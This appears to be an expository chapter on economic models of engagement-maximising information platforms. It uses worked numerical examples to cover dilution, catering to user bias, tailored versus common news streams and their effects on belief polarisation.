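So far, Carla could absorb the whole truth instantly if the owner let her. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) limit how fast a user can take in information. This limit changes both when she leaves and what she believes at that point.

Hébert and Zhong (2022) gave a worked example in an earlier version of the paper. The user starts at one half, gains 1 from a right decision and loses 1 from a wrong one, and pays 2 for each unit of time. Relevant signals arrive at random at rate $\alpha$, and each is right with probability $p$. Her limited capacity means that signals can be frequent or decisive but not both:

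$$\alpha\left[H\!\left(\tfrac12\right)-H(p)\right]\leq 1,\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

$H$ is Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so the bracket is the amount of uncertainty one signal removes. When she works at full capacity, her average wait, $1/\alpha$, equals that amount.

If the user could choose the signals herself, she would pick ones that are right 73 per cent of the time. Acting on such a signal is worth 0.46 on average, and the wait of 0.11 reduces that by 0.22, leaving 0.24. A more reliable signal would take more extra time than the added accuracy is worth.

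The owner would rather send rarer, more decisive signals. If they are right 92 per cent of the time, acting on one is worth 0.83 to her. The average wait is now 0.40, which reduces her payoff by 0.81 and leaves her with 0.02. This is still better than leaving with nothing, so she stays nearly four times as long. The owner can make the signals slightly rarer and more decisive than this, as the last row shows.

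| Signals | Accuracy | Average wait | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own choice | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Rarer and more decisive | 91.6% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| The owner's best | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0 |

The system can't make the user certain of the answer. Even at full capacity, that would take 0.69 units of time on average and reduce the user's payoff by 1.39, while certainty is worth only 1.

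The zero in the last row is Hébert and Zhong's main result, and it holds well beyond this example. Let $\hat u(q)$ be what a user gets by acting on belief $q$, $\kappa$ the cost of her time, $\chi$ her capacity and $H$ now any suitable measure of how much a belief reflects learning (minus the entropy, in the example). Then

$$E[\hat u(q_\tau)]-\hat u(q_0)\;\geq\;\kappa E[\tau]\;\geq\;\frac{\kappa}{\chi}\,E\left[H(q_\tau)-H(q_0)\right]$$

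Under the first inequality, the information must be worth the time it takes, or the user wouldn't start. Under the second, she can't learn faster than her capacity allows. An owner who gains from any kind of learning keeps increasing it until both hold with equality. The user is then no better off than if she had decided using what she already knew, without opening the app.

The user gains nothing from being free to leave at any moment, because the owner scatters the decisive signals among a mass of filler, which Hébert and Zhong call *dilution*. Her belief doesn't change until a decisive signal arrives, so she never knows just enough more to benefit from leaving. When the signal does arrive, it moves her belief past the point at which she would have chosen to stop. Until then she is exactly as uncertain as at the start, so the owner never has a reason to change the plan, and his promise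 to follow it is credible.

Social media users who spend hours on an app and say they get little from it would fit this account. Hébert and Zhong contrast it with a theory by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in which people scroll now and regret it later because their preferences are inconsistent over time. Both theories predict heavy use with little benefit, so observing it doesn't favour either.

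### Extreme beliefs that are usually right

The same user who would have stopped at 73 per cent confidence leaves at 92 per cent. Hébert and Zhong prove in general that an engagement-maximising owner leaves users with beliefs outside the range they would have chosen to reach. They loosely connect this result to the "rabbit holes" that recommendation algorithms are said to lead people down. There are exceptions, such as when a user would have chosen to become certain anyway, because her beliefs cannot then become more extreme.

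"Extreme" here means confident. The signals are honest and the user interprets them correctly, so when she is 92 per cent sure, she is right 92 per cent of the time. Engagement-seeking has cut her error rate from 27 per cent to 8 per cent, but it has made her wait longer than she thought the extra accuracy was worth. Hébert and Zhong's other example makes this look rather benign. A teacher wants a student to learn as much as possible, but the student cares only about passing a test. The teacher therefore teaches the test material more thoroughly than the student would like.

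These beliefs are not polarised either, although the 2022 version called them "belief polarization". Suppose two users both start at one half and receive independent streams. With the signals they would have chosen, they end on opposite sides 39 per cent of the time, and the average gap between their beliefs is 0.18. With the owner's signals, they end on opposite sides only 14 per cent of the time, because more decisive evidence more often leads both of them to the truth. When they do end on opposite sides, they are much further apart (0.85 instead of 0.46), but the average gap across all cases falls to 0.12.

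Without the capacity limit, there is no such effect on final beliefs. In Saeedi and colleagues' example, Carla wants to know the answer for certain and eventually does, but later than she would have chosen.

The effect also depends on which kind of attention earns the owner money. If all attention does, he sends only material on the user's own question, because she will sit through more of it than of anything else. If only her attention to adverts or sponsored stories does, he gives her exactly the information on her question that she would have chosen and adds enough irrelevant material to use up the benefit. Hébert and Zhong show this for the case where entropy measures her capacity. In the example, she would leave 73 per cent sure after an average of 0.23 units of time, with a little over half of that time spent on irrelevant material. Two companies that both "maximise engagement" can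 therefore leave their users with quite different beliefs about the same fact.

### When the owner can't take everything

In Hébert and Zhong's 2022 model, the platform's owner knows exactly what the user values and controls everything she learns. They present this as what platforms are aiming for with unlimited data and computing power, but don't claim that platforms have achieved it.

The control matters because the owner needs news that moves beliefs in large jumps. If every story were hedged and added only a little to the last, the user's belief would move gradually. She would then pass through 73 per cent on the way from 50 to 92, and she would leave at that point because it is where she wants to stop. Hébert and Zhong prove that when beliefs can only move gradually and there are two possible answers, the owner can do no better than to give her the information she would have chosen for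 herself, so she keeps the whole 0.24. The owner therefore has a reason to prefer sensational stories to careful ones, even if he has no interest in what anybody believes.

Knowing the user's preferences also matters, as Carla's example shows. Suppose some readers discount at 0.25 and others at 0.5, and the owner, who can't tell them apart, must release the truth at one of those two rates. At 0.25, the impatient readers leave immediately. At 0.5, everyone stays for two weeks on average, and the prospect of learning the truth is worth 2/3 to a patient reader, who would have stayed for 1/2. If fewer than half the readers are patient, the owner earns more from the faster rate, and the patient readers keep the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. A better-designed stream might recover some of that difference, but he would need a profile of each reader to be sure of taking all of it.

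The user may also value her time more the longer she stays. Hébert and Zhong analysed this case in an extension that assumes the possible answers are symmetric. They found that the owner's signals become less decisive over time, so the people who wait longest get the least reliable answers.

If the user in the example could pay in money, she would pay up to 0.24 for the signals that suit her best. An owner who sold access would want to supply those signals because he could charge the most for them. A monopolist might still charge the full 0.24, but the user would have her answer in about a quarter of the time it takes when the system is funded by attention.

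All of these models give the user a single source, which may be their least realistic assumption. If another app has the same accident figures, Carla can go to whichever will tell her sooner instead of choosing between waiting and voting in ignorance. Each owner then has a reason to be slightly quicker than the other. Hébert and Zhong leave competition between senders to a 2020 paper by Jan Knoepfle, where it is the main subject. How much a rival app protects a real reader depends on whether it has the facts she wants and whether she would think to look for it.

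## How a system tailors disclosure to a user's bias

Ben, unlike Carla, can become less sure than he was at the start. He thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that the lower limit worked, and he would stay longer if he began to doubt that it failed. The owner can create that doubt without publishing anything false. For the first week or two, the owner publishes the answer only if it is the one Ben expects, that the limit failed. Proof may therefore reach Ben at any moment if the limit failed, but he hears nothing if it worked, so the longer he hears nothing, the less sure he becomes that it failed.

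Saeedi and colleagues call it *catering to the bias* when a system first reveals the answer the user leans towards, if that answer is true, and leaves the other answer for later. They use the phrase mainly for a system and a user who disagree, but the order of disclosure is the same when the two agree, and that case is easier to follow.

### An owner who agrees with Ben

Suppose Ben has to give his residents' association a probability that the limit worked. He scores 1 minus twice the squared distance between his number and the truth, which is 1 or 0. His best number is his honest belief $\mu$, and on average it earns him

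$$v(\mu)=1-2\mu(1-\mu)$$

This is 1 if Ben is certain, 0.5 if his belief is 0.5, and 0.68 at his starting belief of 0.2. He discounts the future at $\delta_A=0.25$ a week. The owner doesn't discount the future ($\delta_P=0$) and, for now, shares Ben's starting belief.

The owner could treat Ben as he treated Carla and release the truth at a constant rate, whichever answer is true. Ben's belief would then stay at 0.2 while he waited. Since leaving is worth 0.68 to him, he would stay only if the rate were at least 0.53, which means an average wait of at most 1.9 weeks, compared with four for Carla.

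Now suppose that only proof of failure can arrive. Let $r$ be the rate at which Ben expects it, allowing for the chance that the limit worked and no such proof exists. His belief can't change on average, so if proof would send it to 0, silence must push it up, at a speed of $r\mu$. The owner sets $r$ so that Ben is only just willing to stay:

$$\delta_A v(\mu)=r\left[1-v(\mu)+\mu v'(\mu)\right]$$

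The left side is what Ben loses by waiting. On the right, $1-v(\mu)$ is what he gains if proof arrives, and $\mu v'(\mu)$ is the change in the value of leaving if it doesn't. That last term is negative while Ben is below one half, because silence is making him less sure. Putting in the formula for $v$ gives the path of his belief while he hears nothing:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=\delta_A\,\frac{1-2\mu+2\mu^2}{2\mu}$$

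Ben's belief rises from 0.2 to one half in about 1.55 weeks. He is then in Carla's position, and the owner switches to her plan, under which either answer can arrive at a rate of 0.25 and silence no longer changes his belief.

| Weeks | Belief of a reader still waiting | Readers with the answer if the limit failed | Readers with the answer if it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 0.30 | 42% | 0% |
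| 0.84 | 0.40 | 62% | 0% |
| 1.55 | 0.50 | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 86% | 46% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 95% | 80% |

The 75 per cent follows from Bayes' rule. To raise Ben's odds that the limit worked from 1/4 to 1, silence has to be four times as likely if it worked as if it failed. No reader hears anything if it worked, so if it failed, a quarter of readers must hear nothing and the other 75 per cent hear that it failed.

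Readers like Ben wait about 1.7 weeks on average if the limit failed and about 5.5 weeks if it worked. Since Ben thinks failure is four times as likely, he expects to wait about 2.5 weeks, compared with 1.9 under the constant rate. The owner gains more than half a week of reading, and Ben is no better off than if he had left at the start.

The reverse order would work badly for the owner, because if only proof of success could arrive, silence would make Ben surer that the limit had failed, and he would soon have no reason to stay. Saeedi and colleagues prove that revealing the likelier answer first is the best plan whenever the owner and Ben share a prior and the owner is more patient. The length of the one-sided period depends on how curved $v$ is. If Ben were voting, as Carla was, his payoff would be a straight line between 0 and one half, and the period would shrink to an instant. If the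 limit had failed, the owner would immediately tell three quarters of readers like Ben, then continue with Carla's plan.

### An owner who disagrees with Ben

The owner need not share Ben's view. His belief here is the one he holds when he writes the rule for releasing news, before the figures come in. (If he already knew the answer, his choice of rule could give it away.) Saeedi and colleagues let the two agree to disagree, so each knows the other's belief and neither learns anything from it. They measure the disagreement by the ratio of the user's odds to the system's:

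$$\ell=\frac{\mu_A}{1-\mu_A}\times\frac{1-\mu_P}{\mu_P}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the user's probability of state 1 and $\mu_P$ is the system's. If Ben is at 0.2 and the owner is at 0.5, $\ell$ is 1/4. A value below 1 means the user assigns state 1 a lower probability than the system does. $\ell$ stays constant however the two beliefs change, as does the ratio of Ana's odds to Ben's under a shared stream.

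This ratio also compares the owner's expected losses from two promises. Suppose he promises to publish proof that the limit failed if he gets it. Ben thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it failed, while the owner thinks the chance is 0.5, so the owner expects to lose a reader less often than Ben expects to be satisfied. The owner's expected loss per unit of value to Ben is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. For a promise to publish proof of success, it is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1/4, which is $\ell$. A low $\ell$ therefore means that the owner can keep a user at a smaller expected loss by promising news that confirms her view than by promising news that contradicts it.

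The disagreement changes the plan as follows.

| | Owner at 0.2 | Owner at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks in which only failure can be revealed | 1.55 | 2.8 |
| Ben's belief by then if he has heard nothing | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Readers with the answer by then if the limit failed | 75% | 86% |
| Average wait if it failed | 1.7 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| Average wait if it worked | 5.5 weeks | 6.2 weeks |

Ben waits longer if he is wrong than if he is right, and most of that difference exists even when the owner agrees with him. Disagreement adds about 0.7 weeks to his wait if he is wrong and takes off about 0.3 if he is right. It slightly lowers his expected wait by his own estimate, from 2.5 weeks to 2.4, but raises it by the owner's, from 3.6 to 3.8.

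The owner pushes Ben past one half, where Ben was most uncertain, because the owner is more confident than Ben that the limit worked. By the time Ben reaches one half, the same silence has raised the owner's belief from 0.5 to 0.8. If the owner then released both answers at a rate of 0.25, he and Ben would each expect the truth to arrive at that rate. If he instead briefly released only proof of failure, at twice the rate, Ben would still expect an answer at a rate of 0.25, but the owner, who thinks failure unlikely, would expect to lose him at a rate of only 0.1. As Ben moves further beyond one half, he becomes surer that the limit worked and so demands faster news. At 0.64 this cancels the owner's advantage.

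The problem is mathematically the same as one in which the owner agrees with Ben but would rather keep him longer when the limit worked than when it failed. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) finds a similar pattern in a courtroom example. The prosecutor wants a conviction but also values delay, and the jurors will acquit unless they learn something new. If she values delay more before a conviction than before an acquittal, and dislikes uncertainty about timing, she searches for an alibi. Proof of innocence may turn up at any time, and until it does, the jurors increasingly believe the defendant is guilty. If she prefers early convictions, she looks for fingerprints, and the jurors increasingly believe the defendant is innocent until she finds them. A sender's preferences about timing can therefore produce one-sided news even when the sender and receiver have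 the same beliefs.

Saeedi and colleagues also offer a reading in which Ben and the owner share a prior, but Ben cares more about learning that the limit failed than that it worked. They call this preference a form of confirmation bias, although Ben still correctly interprets the news he receives. Both readings lead to the same stream, so an outsider who saw an app give doubters the confirming answer first could not tell whether the doubters held a different belief from the owner or preferred that kind of news.

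### When the system caters and when it doesn't

For an owner who is more patient than the user, one threshold determines what comes first:

$$\mu_P^*(\mu_A)=\mu_A+\frac{\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,v'(\mu_A)}{v(\mu_A)+\dfrac{\delta_P}{\delta_A-\delta_P}\,v(1)}$$

The threshold is 0 if the formula gives a number below 0, and 1 if it gives a number above 1. According to Proposition 4 in Saeedi and colleagues' paper, the owner gradually reveals only answer 0 while his own belief is above the threshold, and only answer 1 while it is below. When his belief reaches the threshold, he starts revealing both answers at the same rate, and the beliefs of anyone still waiting stop changing.

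With Ben's $v$ and an owner who doesn't discount, the threshold is 0 for any user below about 0.29 and 1 for any user above about 0.71. Users with leanings that strong get their favoured answer first, whatever the owner believes. Catering is therefore common in this model, but for users between those values the order can reverse. For a user at 0.4, the threshold is about 0.22. She leans slightly towards failure, but an owner at 0.1 is much surer of it. He gives up little by promising to reveal success, because he doubts he will ever have to keep the promise, so he starts with success, the answer she thinks less likely.

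It can also go further than it did with Ben. Proposition 5 describes a case in which the owner only ever reveals one answer gradually. For a payoff that is symmetric about one half, like Ben's, this answer is 0 whenever

$$\ell\;\leq\;1+\frac{(\delta_A-\delta_P)\,v'(0)}{\delta_A v(0)}$$

provided the right side is positive. (The proposition as printed swaps the two answers, but the version here follows from the threshold above.) With $\delta_P=0$ the right side is $-1$, so the case can't arise. If the owner discounts at 0.2, only a little less than Ben, the right side is 0.6, and the $\ell$ of 1/4 is well below it. The app then never publishes proof of success while Ben is waiting. If the limit failed, proof arrives at a rate of about 2.7 a week at first. The rate falls to about 0.45 and then rises without limit, so after about 6.1 weeks of silence Ben can be certain that the limit worked.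 He has learned the truth without receiving a single message about it. If the limit failed, readers like him wait only 1.1 weeks on average.

An owner with the same prior as Ben but less patience would stay silent for about 1.5 weeks and then reveal everything. Proposition 3 covers the case where the user leans further towards 0 than the owner does. The owner still starts with silence. If the answer is 0, he then reveals it to some users all at once and to the others gradually. If the answer is 1, he reveals it only at the end, on a fixed date.

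If the owner thinks the limit is equally likely to have worked or failed, and discounts at a rate of 0.5, twice Ben's, his best plan is to say nothing for about 0.7 weeks. If the limit failed, roughly four in five readers like Ben get the proof at that point, and the rest get it over the following weeks. If it worked, they all find out after about 4.9 weeks. Some disclosure remains gradual whenever the owner and user disagree, but the initial silence disappears if they disagree strongly enough. So even an owner who wants revenue quickly tailors disclosure to the user's bias when their beliefs differ.

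### What Ben can infer from silence

If Ben knows the rule, none of these plans gives him a false story, or even a misleading selection of true ones. He receives proof that the limit failed only if it did. The plans harm him by delaying the correction when his bias is wrong. He waits several times as long for it as he would have waited for confirmation, even though the owner could have published either answer on the first day.

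During that delay his belief moves in the right direction. If the limit worked and the owner is at 0.5, the belief of every reader like Ben rises from 0.2 to 0.64 in the first 2.8 weeks. If the limit failed, these readers' initial bias was correct, but the 14 per cent who are still waiting at that point now lean towards the wrong answer. They will learn the truth if they keep reading, but any who have to stop early will leave worse informed than they arrived.

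The same owner sends Ana, whose belief starts at 0.8, the mirror image of Ben's stream. If the limit worked, 86 per cent of readers like her have proof within 2.8 weeks, and the others' belief has fallen to 0.36 because they have heard nothing. The average belief is then 0.91 in her group and 0.64 in Ben's. In this example, streams that cater to opposite biases narrow the gap between the groups from 0.60 to 0.27 while they wait.

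This depends heavily on how readers interpret days without news. Suppose Ana and Ben keep reading but ignore those days, an error known as selection neglect. Most readers like Ana still receive proof that the limit worked, and the rest stay at 0.8, so their average belief is 0.97. Ben stays at 0.2. The gap has grown to 0.77, although the owner has published the same news. A tailored stream can therefore reduce belief polarisation among readers who understand how it selects stories and increase polarisation among those who don't. Few users of a real feed know which stories it would have shown them if the facts had been different.

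However, the owner might lose such readers. He slows the news down on the assumption that silence is making Ben less sure. After a third of a week, staying is worth only about 0.62 to a reader who knows the schedule but whose belief is still 0.2, while leaving is worth 0.68, so that reader leaves with his original belief. An owner who noticed this would have to design a different stream. The optimal plan for readers who update correctly is therefore a poor guide to what a company would send to readers who don't.

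### Commitment, further answers and unknown beliefs

The plans also assume that the owner sticks to them. An owner more patient than Ben has nothing to gain by redesigning the plan halfway through, because the best way to continue depends only on the two current beliefs and Ben is never more than barely willing to stay. But the owner still has to follow the plan from moment to moment. Whenever it requires him to publish proof, he would rather withhold it for another day, because publishing it loses him a reader. An automated feed might be enough to hold him to the plan, if he doesn't interfere with it.

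The less patient owner is more tempted to break his commitment, since he could extend his opening silence just as he could have put off Carla's fixed date. Saeedi and colleagues say their commitment assumption often matters when both sides discount the future. Koh and colleagues prove that, for almost any preferences, a sender who can commit only for an instant at a time can still do as well as one who can commit permanently, again by releasing hints along the way. Their theorem assumes a common prior, but it allows the sender's preferences to depend on which answer is true. Since disagreement is equivalent to such a preference, the result should carry over to catering. The hints would then change how Ben's belief moves while he waits, without lowering the owner's revenue.

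A question with more than two answers is harder. If accidents might have fallen a lot, fallen a little, stayed level or risen, a user can lean towards the middle, and the owner has no single opposite answer to hold back. Koh and colleagues' theory covers any finite number of answers. In one application, a sender presents a project of unknown quality. She likes to keep her audience if the project is good and dislikes keeping it if the project is bad. Her best plan is to reveal the mediocre qualities at the start, the bad ones gradually, from less bad to worse, and the good ones on fixed dates, with the best last. Listeners who remain become more polarised in the sense that they expect either something very good or something very bad. This sender wants more than attention, so her plan doesn't show how an app would treat Ben. It does show that the order of expected answer first and unexpected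 answer later may not hold when a question has more than two answers.

Each message in these examples also removes all of the user's uncertainty about the matter, which usually would not happen under the limits on attention in Hébert and Zhong's model.

Finally, the owner has to know Ben's starting belief. Suppose an owner who agrees with a reader at 0.2 designs a stream for him, then sends it to other people. Someone at 0.1 values the stream at 0.72 and could get 0.82 by leaving, so she leaves at once, no better informed than before. Someone at 0.3 values it at 0.64 and could get only 0.58 by leaving, so she stays and is 0.06 better off. The owner therefore loses some of a reader's time if he overestimates how sure she is, and can lose her altogether if he underestimates it. Months of clicks may be enough to show that Ben is near 0.2. If the owner doesn't have that data, or the law forbids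 him to use it, he has to find one stream that will keep both Ben and Ana.

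## One stream for everyone compared with one for each type

Suppose the owner knows that half his readers start at 0.8, like Ana, and half at 0.2, like Ben, but can't tell which are which. He has to send them all the same stories, and the silence that kept Ben reading no longer works for everyone. If the app publishes only proof that the limit failed, each day without such proof strengthens both readers' belief that it worked. Ben moves towards 0.5, where the truth is worth most to him, but Ana moves towards certainty, where it is worth almost nothing to her, so she leaves.

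Offering both tailored streams and letting readers choose wouldn't help the owner, because each reader would pick the stream designed for the other. Ben's own stream is worth 0.68 to him, the same as leaving, while Ana's would be worth about 0.74. If the limit worked, her stream quickly publishes proof, so after two or three days of silence Ben could leave more confident that he was right. Ana would choose Ben's stream for the same reason. Zhai (2025), in *The Optimal Level of Consultation*, reaches a similar result for a seller of information who earns more the longer a client stays. When clients hold different priors, the seller can't get them to choose different contracts according to those priors and offers everyone the same one.

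### Holding both readers, then releasing one

The owner's simplest common stream releases the truth at the constant rate that would have kept Ben for 1.9 weeks on average. It keeps Ana just as long, and everybody leaves with the right answer.

The system can usually earn more from an audience this divided by letting part of it leave. Saeedi and colleagues find that the best common stream has two phases. In the first, the system keeps both types. It then sends a signal that makes one type certain enough to leave but keeps the other uncertain enough to stay. In the second phase, the system can cater to the remaining type's bias.

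A simple stream for Ana and Ben shows why this is worthwhile. Suppose the owner has a provisional report on the speed limit that points to the true answer 80 per cent of the time. A favourable report quadruples a reader's odds that the limit worked, and an unfavourable one divides them by 4.

| | Before the report | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's belief | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
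| Ben's belief | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

After a favourable report, leaving is worth 0.89 to Ana, so she leaves. Ben is now at one half, as Carla was, so the owner can keep him for another four weeks on average. After an unfavourable report, Ben leaves and Ana stays.

Readers will also wait for the report. It raises what each of them can expect from 0.68 to 0.76, so the owner can hold it back for about half a week on average if he releases it at a random moment. One Ana and one Ben together then give him half a week each, plus four weeks from whichever of them remains, for a total of 5.0 weeks. Releasing the truth to both would have given him 3.8 weeks. A more refined stream could give him slightly more, but this one shows that an owner can gain by letting a reader leave only partly informed.

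How far apart the readers start matters a great deal. If they started at 0.4 and 0.6, constant release of the truth would keep both for an average of 3.7 weeks. A report that moved one of them to 0.5 and made the other leave would reduce the average to about 2.1 weeks. The owner would therefore prefer to keep both until they learned the truth, so a common stream need not leave anyone misinformed.

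### Faster, but less accurate

The tailored streams from the previous section provide a comparison with the same motive. Suppose the limit worked, and the owner initially thought success and failure were equally likely.

| | Report, then truth for one type | Tailored streams | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's average wait | 1.3 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 0 |
| Ben's average wait | 3.7 weeks | 6.2 weeks | 0 |
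| Ana's average final accuracy | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's average final accuracy | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

The common stream is faster because the owner can't exploit each reader's bias separately, and because he lets one reader go early. Letting that reader go early also makes the stream less accurate. One time in five the report is misleading, and Ben leaves at 0.06, further from the truth than when he opened the app. The report is honest and Ben interprets it correctly, but it isn't conclusive and he has no reason to wait for anything better.

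Saeedi and colleagues find the same trade-off: the common stream reveals information faster, but personalised streams provide better information. They prove that a user with a tailored stream leaves only once she has learned the truth, unless something else interrupts her. Personalisation in this model therefore delays final beliefs without distorting them. Pariser feared nearly the opposite, that tailored news would leave people permanently misinformed.

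Ana and Ben have no reason to prefer either stream, because by their own estimates each is worth 0.68 to them, the same as never opening the app. The common stream saves them time, but its lower accuracy exactly offsets that benefit. Full disclosure would be worth 1. Any case for one kind of engagement-seeking stream over the other in this example therefore has to rest on the effect on other people.

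### Readers who leave by chance

Saeedi and colleagues add a constant chance, at a rate of 0.05, that a reader leaves for reasons unrelated to the news, such as having a deadline, losing interest or deleting the app. If the unit of time is a week, about one reader in twenty leaves this way each week, and about 39 per cent would be gone after ten weeks even if no news arrived. Some users of a tailored stream now leave before they learn the truth.

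The departures also make the owner less patient, because a reader he hopes to keep next month may be gone by then. The reader doesn't demand faster news in return, because she was only just willing to stay and so loses nothing by being called away. For Ben and an owner at 0.5, the period in which the app will publish only proof of failure grows from 2.8 weeks to about 3.4. Because he might lose Ben, the owner holds back the unwelcome answer for longer, so Ben is more likely to leave without it.

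Saeedi and colleagues simulate 10,000 paths of this model. The "high types" are 60 per cent of users and start with a belief of 0.647 in state 1. The "low types" are the other 40 per cent and start at 0.196. Both types discount at 0.25.

The tailored streams cater to each type's bias until silence has raised low types' belief to about 0.71 or lowered high types' belief to about 0.43, and then start releasing both answers. (Proposition 7 in the paper, which covers chance departures, has the two answers the wrong way round. The favoured answer comes first, as in Proposition 4.)

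The table shows how many users learn the truth before they leave. Its last two rows are calculated from the model's formulas at the stated exit rate.

| | High types | Low types | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, simulation | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| State 0, simulation | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| State 1, from the formulas | 89% | 74% | 83% |
| State 0, from the formulas | 77% | 94% | 84% |

The published shares look too low for an exit rate of 0.05. They show an asymmetry of 30 to 40 percentage points, while the formulas give one of 15 to 17 points in the same direction, so the direction is more certain than the size.

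The asymmetry comes from the order of disclosure. If the state is 1, low types can't receive any proof for about 3.5 weeks, and 16 per cent of them leave during that time. After that, proof arrives at a rate of 0.36 a week while users leave at a rate of 0.05, so 88 per cent of the remaining 84 per cent eventually get it, which gives the 74 per cent in the table. High types have no such wait, and about 58 per cent of them receive proof within the first 1.6 weeks, before many have left.

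In either state, the users who don't learn the truth are mostly those whose starting view was wrong. According to the formulas, 83 per cent of users learn the truth in one state and 84 per cent in the other, but these averages don't show that the stream affects users differently depending on their starting view. A company that measured how well informed its users were on average could miss the same difference in its own data.

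When the state is 1, low types who leave without seeing proof have still learned something from its absence. They leave with beliefs between 0.20 and 0.71, so they are typically unsure, and few are as wrong as when they arrived. Low types learn less from the common stream. In the simulation, only about 25 per cent of them learn that the state is 1, and about 60 per cent still hold beliefs below 0.2. High types are the larger group, so the owner would lose more if they left.

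The difference between 30 per cent and 25 per cent is small, and most of the advantage of tailoring comes from its effect on everybody else. Even if the remaining 15 per cent of low types under the common stream were certain of the truth, the group's average belief in state 1 couldn't exceed 0.52. Under tailoring, the published shares imply an average between 0.44 and 0.80.

### When other people bear the cost of an error

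Ben's mistake about speed limits may matter little to him but a lot to his neighbours. He can decide whether the answer is worth another week of reading to him, but he has no reason to consider their interests. So it matters who is wrong and when, as well as how many people are wrong.

Suppose the limit worked, and the whole city votes on it one week after Ana and Ben start reading. Under the tailored streams, about 66 per cent of readers like Ana have proof by then that it worked. Among the rest of her group, the probability given to the limit having worked has fallen to 0.57, and among readers like Ben it has risen to 0.43. The average probability that readers give to the truth has risen from 0.50 to 0.64, but all readers like Ana still vote yes and all readers like Ben still vote no. If readers like Ben are a slight majority, the city rejects a policy that works, even though about a third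 of readers have proof that it does.

In that week the common stream would have done more for the vote. There is a 69 per cent chance that a favourable report has arrived, in which case Ben's belief is at one half or he already knows the truth. If the vote were six months away, tailored streams would do more. Almost every reader with a tailored stream would know the answer, unless they had left by chance. Under the common stream there would still be a one-in-five chance that a misleading report had made Ben leave with a belief of 0.06. Because everyone sees the same report, all readers like Ben would make the same mistake, and their errors couldn't cancel out in the count.

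A vaccine raises a different problem, because infection spreads between people who live near each other. Suppose that the vaccine is safe (state 1), that people get vaccinated only when they have proof of this, and that an outbreak dies out once half a town is vaccinated. With the simulation's shares under tailoring, a town with the same mix of users as the whole population would reach 54 per cent and be protected. If the high and low types lived in separate towns, the national figure would still be 54 per cent, but the low types' town would reach only 30 per cent. The delay matters too, because people who start out doubtful can catch and spread the disease while they wait for proof.

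Tailoring does better in these examples if the people who start out wrong are few and scattered, or if the decision can wait. But an engagement-seeking owner has no reason to check whether either is true. He speeds up or slows down the news to keep a reader on the app, without considering Ben's neighbours.

### Does tailoring have to polarise more?

Saeedi and colleagues argue from their simulation that personalised communication need not polarise users more than uniform communication. One example is enough to establish this, since the claim is only about what is possible. The formulas also support it. If the state is 1 and users interpret silence correctly, the gap between the average beliefs of high and low types falls from 0.45 to about 0.05 under tailored streams, even with chance departures. But one numerical example can't show how often tailored streams would polarise users less than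 a common one, and the common stream's poor performance depends on an audience so divided that the owner prefers to lose part of it.

The result also depends on how users interpret silence. If they ignored it but stayed just as long, low types who left without proof would still be at 0.196 and high types at 0.647. The gap calculated from the formulas would then be about 0.17 instead of 0.05. With the simulation's lower learning shares, it would be 0.46, so tailoring would not have reduced it. The common stream for Ana and Ben is safer in this respect because its messages are equally likely to arrive at any moment whether or not the limit worked, so readers lose no information by ignoring days without messages.

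A rival model, in *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (Hu, Li and Segal, 2019), makes the same fair comparison between two attention-seeking senders but reaches a less reassuring conclusion about personalised news. In the model, left-wing, centrist and right-wing voters want to know which of two candidates is fitter for office. A news company, which earns more when voters give it more attention, sends either one signal to everyone or a separate signal to each type. Absorbing information takes effort, and voters tune out if it isn't worth it, so the company reduces the news to a recommendation to vote for one candidate or the other.

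A left-wing voter would back the left-wing candidate without any news, so news is useful to her only if it sometimes persuades her to cross party lines. That takes strong evidence, which is tiring to absorb and so must be rare. Her personalised signal therefore usually gives weak support to her own party's candidate and occasionally gives strong support to the other. For example, if she starts with a 0.5 probability that the right-wing candidate is fitter, the signal might lower it to 0.4 four times in five and raise it to 0.9 otherwise. A right-wing voter who also starts at 0.5 would usually move to 0.6 and occasionally to 0.1.

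The broadcast signal has to suit both wings, so it favours each candidate equally often. Hu and colleagues prove that it attracts less attention from every type of voter than a personalised signal would. Attention in their model measures how much a signal tells people, so this result agrees with Saeedi and colleagues that tailored news is better. The two models disagree about polarisation largely because they assume different starting beliefs. Ana and Ben begin with very different beliefs about the fact, and enough true information of any kind will bring those beliefs together. Hu and colleagues' voters want different policies but share a prior about the candidates' fitness. A broadcast leaves their beliefs about fitness identical, so separate signals can only make those beliefs diverge. Whether tailoring divides an audience may therefore depend on whether its members already disagreed about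 the fact in question.

Hu and colleagues mainly study a third outcome, how far apart the candidates' policies end up. With a broadcast, a candidate who wants to win by changing policy must attract the centrist voters, because everyone hears the same recommendation. With personalised news and no centrist majority, any group may decide the election, and the group that is easiest to win over limits how extreme the candidates can be. If even that group is hard to win over, the candidates can move further apart than under a broadcast. This happens when absorbing news takes enough effort and the voters on both wings have strong policy preferences. Otherwise, personalisation doesn't increase the distance.

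Neither model describes a feed that ranks posts by what people click. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that personalisation polarised users' clicks more than giving extra weight to active engagement did. People clicked more on items near the top of the list and on items that matched their politics. In a common ranking, clicks from one side partly offset clicks from the other. Personalisation weakened this effect, so each side's favourites rose further in its own list. This is evidence against assuming that personalisation is harmless in practice, but the experiment measured clicks, and someone can click on a one-sided article without changing her mind.

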